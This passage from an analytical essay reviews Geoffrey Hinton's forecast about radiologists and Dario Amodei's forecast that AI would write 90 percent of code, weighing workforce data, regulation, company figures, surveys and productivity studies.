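Applied Radiology's *Academic Radiologists Look for Help from AI to Meet Demands* seems to contradict this, attributing 73 to 88 percent of future growth in imaging to population growth. The difference probably comes from the forecasters' assumptions. The Neiman Institute projects that imaging will grow by 16.9 to 26.9 percent by 2055 if people keep having scans at current rates, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage*. Under that assumption, only a larger or older population can add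 scans. But the caseload grew about as much between 2018 and 2025 as the institute expects over three decades.

Faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans. Mousa gives the example of the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year. As departments digitised, the typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient sent home from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. The number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, without a matching rise in visits to doctors. Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs.

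Scanners also became faster in those years, so digital images don't explain all of the growth in demand. But they plausibly contributed, because doctors who would often decide without a scan when the report took three days will order one if they can have the report within the hour. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became a common choice. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that AI is already increasing demand by making scans cheaper and faster to produce, but doesn't estimate the size of the increase.

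Even when AI reads scans, technologists still have to operate the scanners, so a shortage of technologists limits how many scans there are to read. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size.

More scans mean more work for radiologists only if each scan still takes some of a radiologist's time. At present it does, partly because radiologists do more than read scans and partly because of the rules.

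### The rest of the working day

Mousa cites a study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, checking whether doctors had ordered the right scan, discussing results with colleagues and teaching.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that people who expected radiologists to disappear confused reading scans with the whole job. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if AI takes over one or two tasks, doctors spend more time on the others. His argument holds only if there is enough other work to fill that time. Suppose a hospital has 100 radiologists and AI takes over all the reading, which takes up 36 percent of their day. The remaining work would be enough for 64 radiologists. The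 hospital would need all 100 only if the number of scans, and the other work that comes with them, rose by 56 percent.

The 36 percent figure is also old and comes from hospital staff. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work from home and have almost no contact with patients. Jeff Chang, who later co-founded Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. Software also can't easily take over procedures guided by imaging, such as opening a blocked artery, but the share of radiologists who do none of this work rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). For radiologists who mostly read scans from home, the other tasks offer much less protection from automation.

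### Approval and the doctor's signature

The FDA holds software that works alone to a higher standard than software that assists a doctor, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Assistive software can use the streamlined route to market, but a licensed doctor has to read the scan and sign the report. The maker of an autonomous tool, Mousa explains, has to prove that the software will reject any image it can't handle, such as a blurry one or one from an unfamiliar scanner.

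IDx-DR, which screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, is one autonomous tool that meets the standard. It can be used only on adults who have never been diagnosed with the eye disease, needs two photographs of the back of the eye at a set resolution, and refers the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. An emergency department could hardly limit its scans so strictly.

Mousa also writes that a company must get new approval whenever it retrains a model, and that this keeps the products in hospitals behind the best research. But since the end of 2022, US law has let a manufacturer agree a plan for future changes with the FDA in advance, and the manufacturer then has to apply again only for changes outside the plan.

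Some hospital leaders think the rules are now the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately. The AuntMinnie opinion article *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him but argues that AI isn't ready to do this on any meaningful scale. Katz's case is strongest for screening mammograms, where AI has matched two radiologists at picking out possible cancers, and much weaker for a general hospital's whole workload.

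### Liability and payment

Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, according to Mousa, and insurers fear software more than doctors because one software fault can affect many patients. Many insurers now cover only scans that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and one, Berkley, sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Gans points out that insurers are responding to a real risk, which changing regulations wouldn't remove. But a manufacturer can take on that risk. The maker of IDx-DR, for example, promises to cover a clinic's losses from the software's errors if the clinic has followed the instructions.

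Payment rules also favour radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the big US public insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. A hospital that let AI report scans alone would save on salaries but lose these payments.

Mousa recounts how payment spread computer-aided detection, a forerunner of today's AI that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it, and by 2010 they were using it for about 74 percent of US mammograms. Yet researchers who studied 43 clinics found that those that had adopted it did 20 percent more biopsies without detecting more cancers. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. Since payment can spread even a tool that doesn't help patients, a lack of payment could well hold back a useful one.

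MedScout, a company that sells market data, finds that payment determines which imaging AI tools become widely used, and that hospitals buy AI to get through more scans with the radiologists they have (Imaging Technology News, *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook*, 2026). Mousa cites an estimate that about half of US radiologists used AI at all in 2024. Radiologists mostly use it to decide which scans to read first, improve images and summarise reports, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

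### If AI read every scan perfectly

Only some of these causes depend on AI making mistakes. The table describes what would happen to each one if a flawless AI system existed tomorrow.

| Cause | With perfect AI |
|---|---|
| Older and larger population | Would persist |
| More scans per person | Would persist, and probably strengthen as reports became faster and cheaper |
| Tasks other than reading | Would persist, but on their own occupy fewer radiologists |
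| Doctor's signature | Would persist until regulators approved the system to work alone |
| Medicare and Medicaid payment | Would persist until the programmes changed their rules |
| Insurers' exclusions | Would fade as insurers saw how few claims there were |
| New approval after retraining | Would rarely matter, since the system would need changing only for new scanners or diseases |

The signature and payment rules matter most because they turn extra scans into extra work for radiologists. Without these rules, a perfect AI system could read the extra scans, and radiologists would gain only the supervision and discussion that came with them. Governments could change both rules fairly quickly, and would have less reason to keep them as AI improved.

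### What the forecast did to medical students

AI put some medical students off radiology. In the UK, about half of nearly 500 students said it made them less likely to consider the specialty, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. team analyzes medical students' views on AI, radiology*. Those who had been taught about AI were more willing to consider radiology. In a US survey of 463 students at 32 schools, one in six said AI had led them to decide against making radiology their first choice, according to Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology*.

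In a survey at all 17 Canadian medical schools, fewer than a third of the students who had radiology in their top three expected AI to replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but more than two-thirds thought it would reduce demand for them, according to Ridley's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?*. Few students had actually changed their first choice. Radiology Business' *Rise of AI keeping some medical students away from radiology* reports that 14 respondents would have put radiology first if it weren't for AI.

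The surveys were about AI in general, so they can't be used to separate Hinton's influence from that of others who were saying similar things. They also measured students' intentions, whereas applications show what students did. Official application figures copied into a forum thread, *trends in radiology applications over time*, go back to before the forecast. Hinton spoke in late October 2016, after most of that year's 1,892 applicants had applied. The next autumn, after students had a year to consider his advice, 1,978 applied. The number fell to 1,788 by autumn 2019 and then recovered.

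Applications to radiology residencies peaked in the 2023 cycle and were 15.5 percent lower for 2026, according to the APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. Some of this reflects a wider decline, but radiology fell further among graduates of US MD-granting medical schools. Their applications to diagnostic radiology were down 18.9 percent from the peak, compared with 9.8 percent across all specialties.

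Fear of AI may be part of the reason, though recent evidence suggests that few students base their choice mainly on it. RT Medical reports that 2.5 percent of 401 Canadian students and residents in a 2026 survey called AI "extremely influential" in their decision about radiology, while 57 percent said it had a slight or moderate effect. The belief that AI will replace radiologists is still common in some places. *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty* (AbuAttallah, Qrareya and colleagues, 2026) found that 32.1 percent of Palestinian students surveyed expected this within their lifetimes.

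### Did the forecast cause the shortage?

If Hinton had created the shortage of radiologists by scaring students away, as people sometimes say, training places should have gone empty, and the shortage should have appeared only after those students would have qualified.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation. Students who applied in autumn 2017 could not have begun practising before 2023, or 2024 if they took a fellowship, but 67 percent of radiologists already called their workplaces understaffed in 2022. The rate at which radiologists left the workforce had also nearly doubled by 2019, and almost half of the period of increase came before the forecast.

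Few residency places went unfilled either. In the US, a national system called the Match assigns new doctors to residency programmes. According to the APDR, the worst year for diagnostic radiology between 2018 and 2025 was 2020, when the Match left 35 of 1,146 places unfilled. The total over the eight years was 105, equal to about 0.3 percent of the number of practising radiologists. Unmatched doctors can take these places afterwards, so the number that stayed empty was probably smaller.

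The number of training places limited the number of new radiologists, and it grew by about 1.7 percent a year between 2018 and 2025. Because there were more applicants than places, a student who chose another specialty usually made room for someone else. Hospitals might have added places faster if nobody had predicted the end of the profession, but there is no good evidence either way.

Other specialties, including family medicine, also have shortages, which Hinton's forecast can't explain. According to the ACR, a federal agency projects that in 2038 the country will have 90 percent of the radiologists it needs and 88 percent of the doctors it needs overall.

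In 2026, programmes offered 1,478 places in diagnostic and interventional radiology, the most ever, and only 35 of them (2.4 percent) stayed empty in the main Match, according to RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever*. But if places continue to increase while applications fall, students' fears will start to affect how many radiologists qualify.

### The economists who disagreed

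Three economists at the University of Toronto doubted Hinton's advice early on. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued that AI makes prediction cheap, and that a diagnosis from an image is a kind of prediction. But prediction is only one part of a decision, and a job involves many decisions. They therefore expected people to keep five roles in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term:

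- choosing which image to take
- using live images during procedures
- interpreting what the software produces
- training software on new technologies
- overruling the software, perhaps because of something it doesn't know about the patient

The list is still largely accurate. Radiologists still check whether a doctor has ordered the right scan, and in the Stockholm mammography study they decided which flagged women to call back. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb did not promise that radiologists would fill these roles. They thought that other specialists might take them, or that a new job might combine radiology with examining biopsies. In the passage Gans quotes, they argue that imaging would still need human work, but they do not predict that demand for radiologists would grow.

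Radiologists have a licence, insurers who insist on a doctor, and payment rules that require one. Programmers have none of these, as a reader of Mousa's article noted, so AI could affect them quite differently even if it were equally good at both jobs. This weakens Gans's current view that radiologists are an encouraging sign for other workers because their job was at clear risk from AI and has survived.

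### Was Hinton right about the direction?

In 2025, Hinton defended his forecast as wrong about timing but not direction. He also said he now expected radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

His defence is fair for image analysis, since AI was behind radiologists on most tasks in 2021 and had caught up with or passed them on several by 2026. It doesn't work for employment, because the number of radiologists rose when his advice implied that it should fall. Employment might still fall if regulators let AI report most scans alone, but workforce planners don't expect it to. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* forecasts a rise from 37,482 radiologists in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055, even if residency programmes add no more places.

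Timing also mattered more than Hinton's defence suggests, because his advice depended on it. If American programmes had stopped taking new radiology residents starting with the March 2017 Match, the doctors matched from 2017 to 2021 would not have trained as radiologists. They had all finished residency by summer 2026 and number about 5,500, or one radiologist in seven.

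## How much code does AI write, and when did it reach 90 percent?

Amodei's code forecast, like Hinton's claim about reading scans, got the direction right but the date wrong. The three to six months he gave ended on 10 September 2025. At Anthropic, AI's share of the code probably passed 90 percent between June and September 2026, nine months to a year late. Google last reported 75 percent, in April 2026. Nobody has measured the share for programmers in general, but those who use AI estimate it at around half.

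### What a company counts

To work out the share, a company divides the lines of code that AI wrote by all the lines written. Both numbers depend on what it includes. Suppose that in one month a company produces the following (the figures are invented):

- 100,000 lines of merged code. Programmers typed 40,000 of them, and AI agents wrote 50,000 from instructions. Autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a line that a programmer has begun, supplied the other 10,000.
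- 200,000 lines of scripts that somebody ran once and threw away, for instance to plot a result. AI wrote 190,000 of them.
- 200,000 lines of practice programs that AI generated as training data for another AI model.

| What the company counts | Lines by AI | All lines | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code, with autocomplete credited to the programmer | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50 percent |
| Merged code, with autocomplete credited to AI | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60 percent |
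| The same, plus throwaway scripts | 250,000 | 300,000 | 83 percent |
| The same, plus generated training data | 450,000 | 500,000 | 90 percent |

The company could truthfully report any of these. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's assessment of the forecast, would count only code that is part of work human employees do or might otherwise have done, which excludes training data. He would ideally include some of the scripts, but they are hard to count. He does include merged code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, such as a web page for viewing experiment results. Under his rule, AI writes 50 or 60 percent of the invented company's code.

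Going from 80 to 90 percent is also a bigger change than it looks, because it more than doubles the amount of AI code for each line that comes from elsewhere. At 50 percent, AI writes one line for every line from elsewhere. At 80 percent it writes four, at 90 percent nine, and at 99 percent ninety-nine.

### Anthropic

Anthropic was far below 90 percent when Amodei made the forecast. Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the "low single digits" until February 2025, according to *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic's own research institute. That month Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs code itself. Earlier chatbots had only suggested code for an engineer to copy. Amodei made his forecast a few weeks later, so the share had to rise by more than 85 percentage points in six months for it to come true.

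In September 2025, as the six months ran out, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that some people thought his prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei answered, "On many teams, not uniformly." Several news articles reported his claim without this qualification.

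Greenblatt compared these remarks with what Anthropic employees had told him privately. He concluded that AI wrote about 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of teams, and that the company average was "more like 50%". He thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if throwaway scripts were included. At The Curve conference, an Anthropic employee had also claimed 90 percent for the whole company, which Redwood Research calls "straightforwardly false".

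This was an outsider's estimate, but Anthropic's later figures support it. If the merged share rose in a straight line from about 3 percent in February 2025 to just over 80 percent in May 2026, it would have been about 45 percent in October 2025.

Individual engineers reached 100 percent much earlier than Anthropic as a whole did. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code by hand for more than two months. He said the figure for the rest of Anthropic was "pretty much 100%". A company spokesperson put it at 70 to 90 percent, and at about 90 percent for Claude Code's own code. Cherny leads the team that makes the tool, so his habits are a poor guide to everyone else's. The spokesperson's range is so wide that it was probably an estimate.

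The first figure with a stated method is for May 2026, when Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code that Anthropic merged. According to a footnote in Anthropic's report, the company's leaders had publicly estimated 90 percent or more because they included scripts and experimental code. Greenblatt had drawn the same distinction seven months earlier. Even so, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* put the leaders' estimate in its headline and the measured figure in the text.

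Anthropic considers the 80 percent figure conservative because its tracking system misses some of the lines that Claude wrote, and because the total includes code generated by non-AI software. If 11 percent of the merged lines came from such software, Claude's 80 percent would be about 90 percent of the lines written by a person or an AI model. Anthropic hasn't published the actual share of code that came from non-AI software.

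The newest figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market flotation, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had more reason to be careful there than Amodei had in an interview.

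"Contributions" could still mean lines of code or separate changes. The same passage measures engineers' output by the code they add to the company's codebase, so the 90 percent probably refers to merged code too. If it also includes throwaway scripts, Anthropic may not yet have reached 90 percent of merged code. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article about the first version of the prospectus, adds to the confusion because its headline refers to Claude's code, which is only part of Anthropic's.

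### Google and other large companies

Google has published the longest series of figures. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an October 2024 earnings call that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (Fortune, 2024). In April 2025 he put the share at around 30 percent, according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026). It reached 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

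| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | over 25 percent |
| Before late February 2025 | low single digits | |
| April 2025 | | about 30 percent |
| Autumn 2025 | about 50 percent (Greenblatt's estimate) | 50 percent |
| January 2026 | 70 to 90 percent | |
| April 2026 | | 75 percent |
| May 2026 | over 80 percent | |
| September 2026 | over 90 percent | |

In early 2025 the share of code written by AI appears to have been about ten times as high at Google as at Anthropic, although Anthropic's main business is AI and its models were among the best at coding. This is probably because the two companies counted different things. Google's figure probably included autocomplete, which was the usual way to write code with AI in 2024, while Anthropic's rose only once it had an agent. If so, the AI code in Google's early figures came mostly from completing lines, and AI wrote few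 whole programs.

By 2026, according to Pichai, Google's engineers had begun directing "fully autonomous digital task forces" but still approved all the code, as Keegan reports. The approval suggests that Google counts something close to merged code, but outsiders can't check the figures. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) similarly calls the timescales in Pichai's account "pretty impossible to fact-check".

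In October 2024, AI at Google wrote about one line of code for every three that people wrote. A year later it wrote one for every one, and by April 2026 it wrote three for every one. The ratio therefore tripled in about a year and then again in about six months. Another tripling would make it nine to one, which is 90 percent. At those speeds, Google might get there between October 2026 and April 2027. The April figure was still in use in late October, when EconoTimes compared it with surveys of programmers.

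The figures for other companies are less complete or too old to show where the companies stand now. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30 percent of its code, and Salesforce gave a similar figure, Nolan reports. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, reported 65 percent of new code in 2026. For OpenAI, Nolan quotes only one researcher, who posts under the name Roon and said that AI wrote 100 percent of his own code.

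Meta wants 65 percent of its engineers to use AI for more than 75 percent of the code they commit to the codebase. It could meet this target without matching Google, though Semafor describes it as aiming for similar levels. If 65 percent of engineers just passed the 75 percent mark, the rest used no AI, and everyone wrote the same amount, AI's share of Meta's code would be 0.65 × 0.75, or about 49 percent. In practice the share would be higher, because the other engineers would use AI too.

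These figures already make the rival forecast of 20 to 30 percent, from IBM's Arvind Krishna, look too low. Google's figure was 50 percent in autumn 2025, which was still closer to Krishna's range than to Amodei's 90 percent. By April 2026 it had risen to 75 percent, much closer to Amodei's forecast.

### Programmers at large

Most code comes from organisations that don't build AI models, and the evidence about them is weaker. In January 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of code on GitHub, the website where most of the world's programmers store and share their work. The study looked at functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) in the programming language Python. AI wrote about 29 percent of the functions from US programmers and a smaller share of those from other countries, according to Nolan.

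This study examined code directly instead of asking people to estimate. But it covers only one language and counts functions, which can be two lines long or two hundred. Papers also take months to review and publish, so the 29 percent figure describes code written before January 2026, probably well before. Coding agents were spreading quickly in that period, so the figure is a poor guide to late 2026.

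Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, asked programmers and their managers what share of the code they contributed in 2025 was "generated or significantly assisted" by AI. The 979 answers averaged 42 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Respondents expected the share to reach 55 percent in 2026 and 65 percent in 2027.

The 42 percent could be too high because it counts "significantly assisted" code, which includes code that a person mostly wrote. Respondents were also estimating from memory, and the survey left out programmers who hadn't used AI at work in the past year. If those programmers made up a fifth of the profession (an invented figure) and wrote as much code as the others, the overall average would be 0.8 × 42, or about 34 percent.

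The figure could also be too low, because Sonar averaged people's shares, which gives a programmer who contributes little code the same weight as one who contributes a lot. Suppose one programmer writes 100 lines without AI, and another produces 1,000 lines, 900 of them written by AI. Their average share is 45 percent, but AI wrote 900 of the 1,100 lines, or 82 percent. Since AI lets people produce much more code, its heaviest users probably account for a large part of the total.

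A second survey gives higher figures, but from a narrower group. Hanover Research surveyed 200 US technology managers for New Relic, which sells software-monitoring tools. All of them worked at larger companies that already used AI for software engineering. Two-thirds said that AI generated or significantly "refactored" between 51 and 75 percent of their organisation's weekly code output. Refactoring means reorganising existing code without changing what it does, so this includes code that people wrote and AI later reorganised.

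Another frequently quoted survey, by the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, found that 51 percent of professional developers used AI tools daily in 2025. This figure measures adoption, so a developer who asks an AI model one question a day counts the same as one who no longer types code.

EconoTimes rightly warns against averaging the surveys with Google's figure, because each covers different people and a different kind of code. None of the surveys comes close to 90 percent. Two-thirds of the managers New Relic surveyed put their company's share of AI-written code at 75 percent or below, though they worked at companies where one would expect high shares.

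### The case that Amodei was nearly right

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, put the forecast in his calendar in March 2025, expecting to laugh at it a year later. When the day came, he largely agreed with it. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), he wrote that AI may well have generated 90 percent of the lines of code written that day, and probably more.

He thought Amodei's mistake was making the change sound too simple. AI had taken over some of the code that people would have written, but it was also producing apps and services that nobody would otherwise have built. People might therefore still be writing as many lines as a year earlier while AI wrote ten times as many, which would make AI's share 10 out of 11 lines, or 91 percent.

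Gruber gave no count, but figures from GitHub lend him some support. Programmers save their work there in sets of changes called commits. Anthropic reports that GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. If people were still making a billion commits a year by hand, or 19 million a week, and AI made all the others, AI's share of commits was 93 percent.

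That calculation is rough. A commit can change one line or ten thousand, and can mix human and AI code. Ordinary automated programs also make commits, and the number of people using GitHub may have grown. Still, a fourteenfold rise is hard to explain without a very large contribution from AI. If "the code" means all code that anyone saves anywhere, including hobby projects and abandoned experiments, the forecast may have come true by the middle of 2026.

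Gruber was generous about the date, though, because he checked after twelve months, when the 90 percent forecast was already six months overdue. The forecast due that week was that AI "may" be writing essentially all code. Even at Anthropic, nearly a fifth of merged lines could still have come from elsewhere two months later. His measure also gives a forgotten weekend project the same weight as a bank's payment system, though people who worry about programmers' work are usually thinking of systems like the bank's.

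### How late was it?

The delay depends on whose code Amodei meant. The table counts from 10 September 2025, the last day of his three to six months.

| Reading of "the code" | When AI reached 90 percent | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | Probably between June and September 2026 | About 9 to 12 months |
| Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | By about May 2026, on its leaders' estimate | Up to about 8 months |
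| Google, new code | Not by 22 April 2026 | At least 7 months |
| All professional programmers | Not yet, judging by the surveys | Nearly 15 months so far |
| Everything saved on GitHub | Perhaps by mid-2026 | Perhaps 9 or 10 months |

The first row is the fairest test of the narrow reading, because merged code is what people usually mean by a company's code. On that reading, reaching 90 percent took 15 to 18 months from the forecast, compared with Amodei's maximum of six. The delay could be much longer for professional programmers in general. If Sonar's respondents are right that the share will average 65 percent in 2027, the first full year to average 90 percent will be 2028 at the earliest, more than two years late. Their estimate may be too low, since Google's share rose by 25 points in about six months.

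The forecast was therefore false for professional code, for Google, and for Anthropic's merged code. It could have been true on time only for all of Anthropic's code, including every script and experiment, and nobody has published a count of that. Amodei's words are also most naturally read as a forecast about code in general, since he spoke of a world in which AI writes the code and didn't mention his own company.

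The forecast that AI would write essentially all code was no more accurate. No company has reported 99 percent, and Anthropic reported "over 90 percent" six months after the forecast date of March 2026. However, Amodei had said only that this "may" happen.

Greenblatt had doubted the forecast from the start, but he still underestimated the delay. In October 2025 he estimated that reaching 90 percent would take 9 to 15 months from the date of the forecast, a range that ended on 10 June 2026. In May, AI's share of the code merged at Anthropic was still only somewhere above 80 percent. His estimate holds only if the company reached 90 percent in the next few weeks, or if one excludes code generated by ordinary software.

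Greenblatt also estimated that his own view had been better than Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit". A bit is a factor of two, so he believed he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei's words implied. Redwood Research read those words as a 65 percent chance of success, which left a 35 percent chance of failure, so Greenblatt would have put the chance of failure at a little over 70 percent. That is a modest advantage, and a single forecast can't show which of the two men is the better forecaster.

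### Did Amodei admit the miss?

Amodei's main defence has been that his critics misunderstood him. In September 2025 he said that people thought he had been wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers", and he made much the same point to Dwarkesh Patel early in 2026. That is a good reply to anyone who mistook a forecast about lines of code for one about jobs, but not to Greenblatt, who counted lines and still found the forecast false.

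Greenblatt objected more to how Amodei talked about the forecast afterwards than to the missed date. Amodei called the forecast "absolutely true" of Anthropic, took most of that back when Benioff questioned him, and then left the news reports uncorrected. Greenblatt doesn't blame the journalists. He points out that Amodei had an interest in appearing right and in making AI progress look fast. Anthropic also asks the public to trust what it reports about the risks of its models, and Greenblatt worries that the company will be just as slow to admit an error if its larger prediction of very powerful AI by early 2027 is wrong.

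He also writes that people often misquote Amodei, and that anyone who read the whole exchange with Benioff could come away with a nearly correct picture. He praises Amodei for making forecasts that others can check, and worries that criticism like his own will discourage company leaders from making more of them. He wanted Anthropic to give an official figure and explain what it included.

A footnote to Anthropic's figure for May 2026 presents the leaders' 90 percent as an estimate that had always included scripts and experimental code, but Amodei mentioned neither in the exchange with Benioff. AI's share of merged code was below 90 percent in May and had presumably been lower still in October, so his statement was wrong, and the company did not say so when it published the figure. Greenblatt's complaint is therefore justified. If the prospectus figure is for merged code, though, what Amodei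 told Benioff about Anthropic was true of the whole company only eleven months later.

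## What has AI-written code changed in programmers' work?

Writing code is only part of a programmer's job, so when AI writes 90 percent of the code, the programmer's workload doesn't fall by 90 percent. AI has greatly increased the amount of code programmers produce, but the amount of finished software has grown much less. A large study of companies that adopted AI coding tools found no clear effect on how many people they employed.

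### What programmers do besides writing code

A programmer who adds a refund button to a shop's website has to type some code. The work also includes:

- deciding what to build, such as whether customers can return part of an order
- designing it to fit the existing payment system
- testing it, including on unusual orders
- reviewing colleagues' code before it joins the shared codebase
- finding the cause when something fails after release

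Writing code makes up 25 to 35 percent of software development work, according to Dubach (2026). The share varies between jobs. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assumes that AI researchers spent about half their time coding before they had AI. He chose that figure because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he considers it very uncertain (Kwa, 2026).

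### How much faster the whole job gets

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI makes part of it faster. Call that part's share of the time s, and suppose AI makes it k times as fast. The accelerated part now takes s/k and the rest still takes 1 − s, so the speed-up for the whole job is:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If coding takes 30 percent of a job's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the job takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the old time, so it is done about 1.37 times as fast. If AI accelerates 80 percent of the work by the same factor, the job is done about 3.6 times as fast.

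| Share of the time that AI accelerates | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50 percent | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80 percent | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |

Better coding models can't raise the speed-up much further in the 30 percent case, because coding already takes up only 4 percent of the shortened job. A larger gain requires a higher s, so AI would also have to speed up testing, review or design.

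The formula assumes that the other tasks take as long as before, but AI can make some of them slower. Suppose review took 10 percent of the original time, and reviewers now need twice as long because they have more code to check. The speed-up then falls from 1.37 to 1.2.

### What happened when researchers timed programmers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, each short enough to finish in an hour or two, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

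The slowdown no longer applies, because AI tools have improved enormously since then. The developers' mistake still matters because most surveys of time saved rely on the same kind of judgement.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks appeared to take less time with AI, by 18 percent for the original developers and 4 percent for the new ones (METR, 2026). But both confidence intervals included no change and a 9 percent slowdown.

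METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit of AI, because many developers stayed out of the trial rather than do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

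One solution is to let everyone use AI but give them different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Each used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a large speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot didn't measure how either model compares with working without AI. The task also had a single number to improve, which suits AI better than deciding what a customer needs.

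### More code than software

Studies of large datasets avoid the trials' recruitment problem, though they can't rule out other causes as well as a randomised trial can. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching users of AI tools with similar developers. Commits rose by 40 percent with autocomplete. The cumulative increase was 140 percent once developers also had agents they directed step by step, and 180 percent with agents that worked on their own.

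Much less of the extra work reached users. Projects increased by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. The researchers also found more new apps on four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

These figures fit the formula fairly well. If the rise in commits measures how much faster coding became, k is 2.8, and a 30 percent rise in releases implies that coding was about 36 percent of the work, close to the top of Dubach's range. The match may be partly luck, since a commit isn't a fixed amount of work, but it shows how a large rise in code can produce a modest rise in software.

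Demirer and colleagues blame the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, so if AI became 10 percent cheaper relative to human work, developers would use only about 2.5 percent more AI for each unit of human work. This suggests that AI and people mostly do different parts of the job, and that adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

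*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) points to code review as the main bottleneck. The study followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. The number of tasks that firms finished and put into use didn't clearly rise, and the study rules out an increase of more than 12 percent.

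The 30 percent rise in code is much smaller than the rise in commits on GitHub, partly because it is an average over whole firms, including programmers who didn't use the new tools. The data also end in March 2026, so they don't cover the latest models.

### Inside the companies that build AI

Anthropic reports a much larger rise in code, with its typical engineer merging eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. In March 2026 it asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

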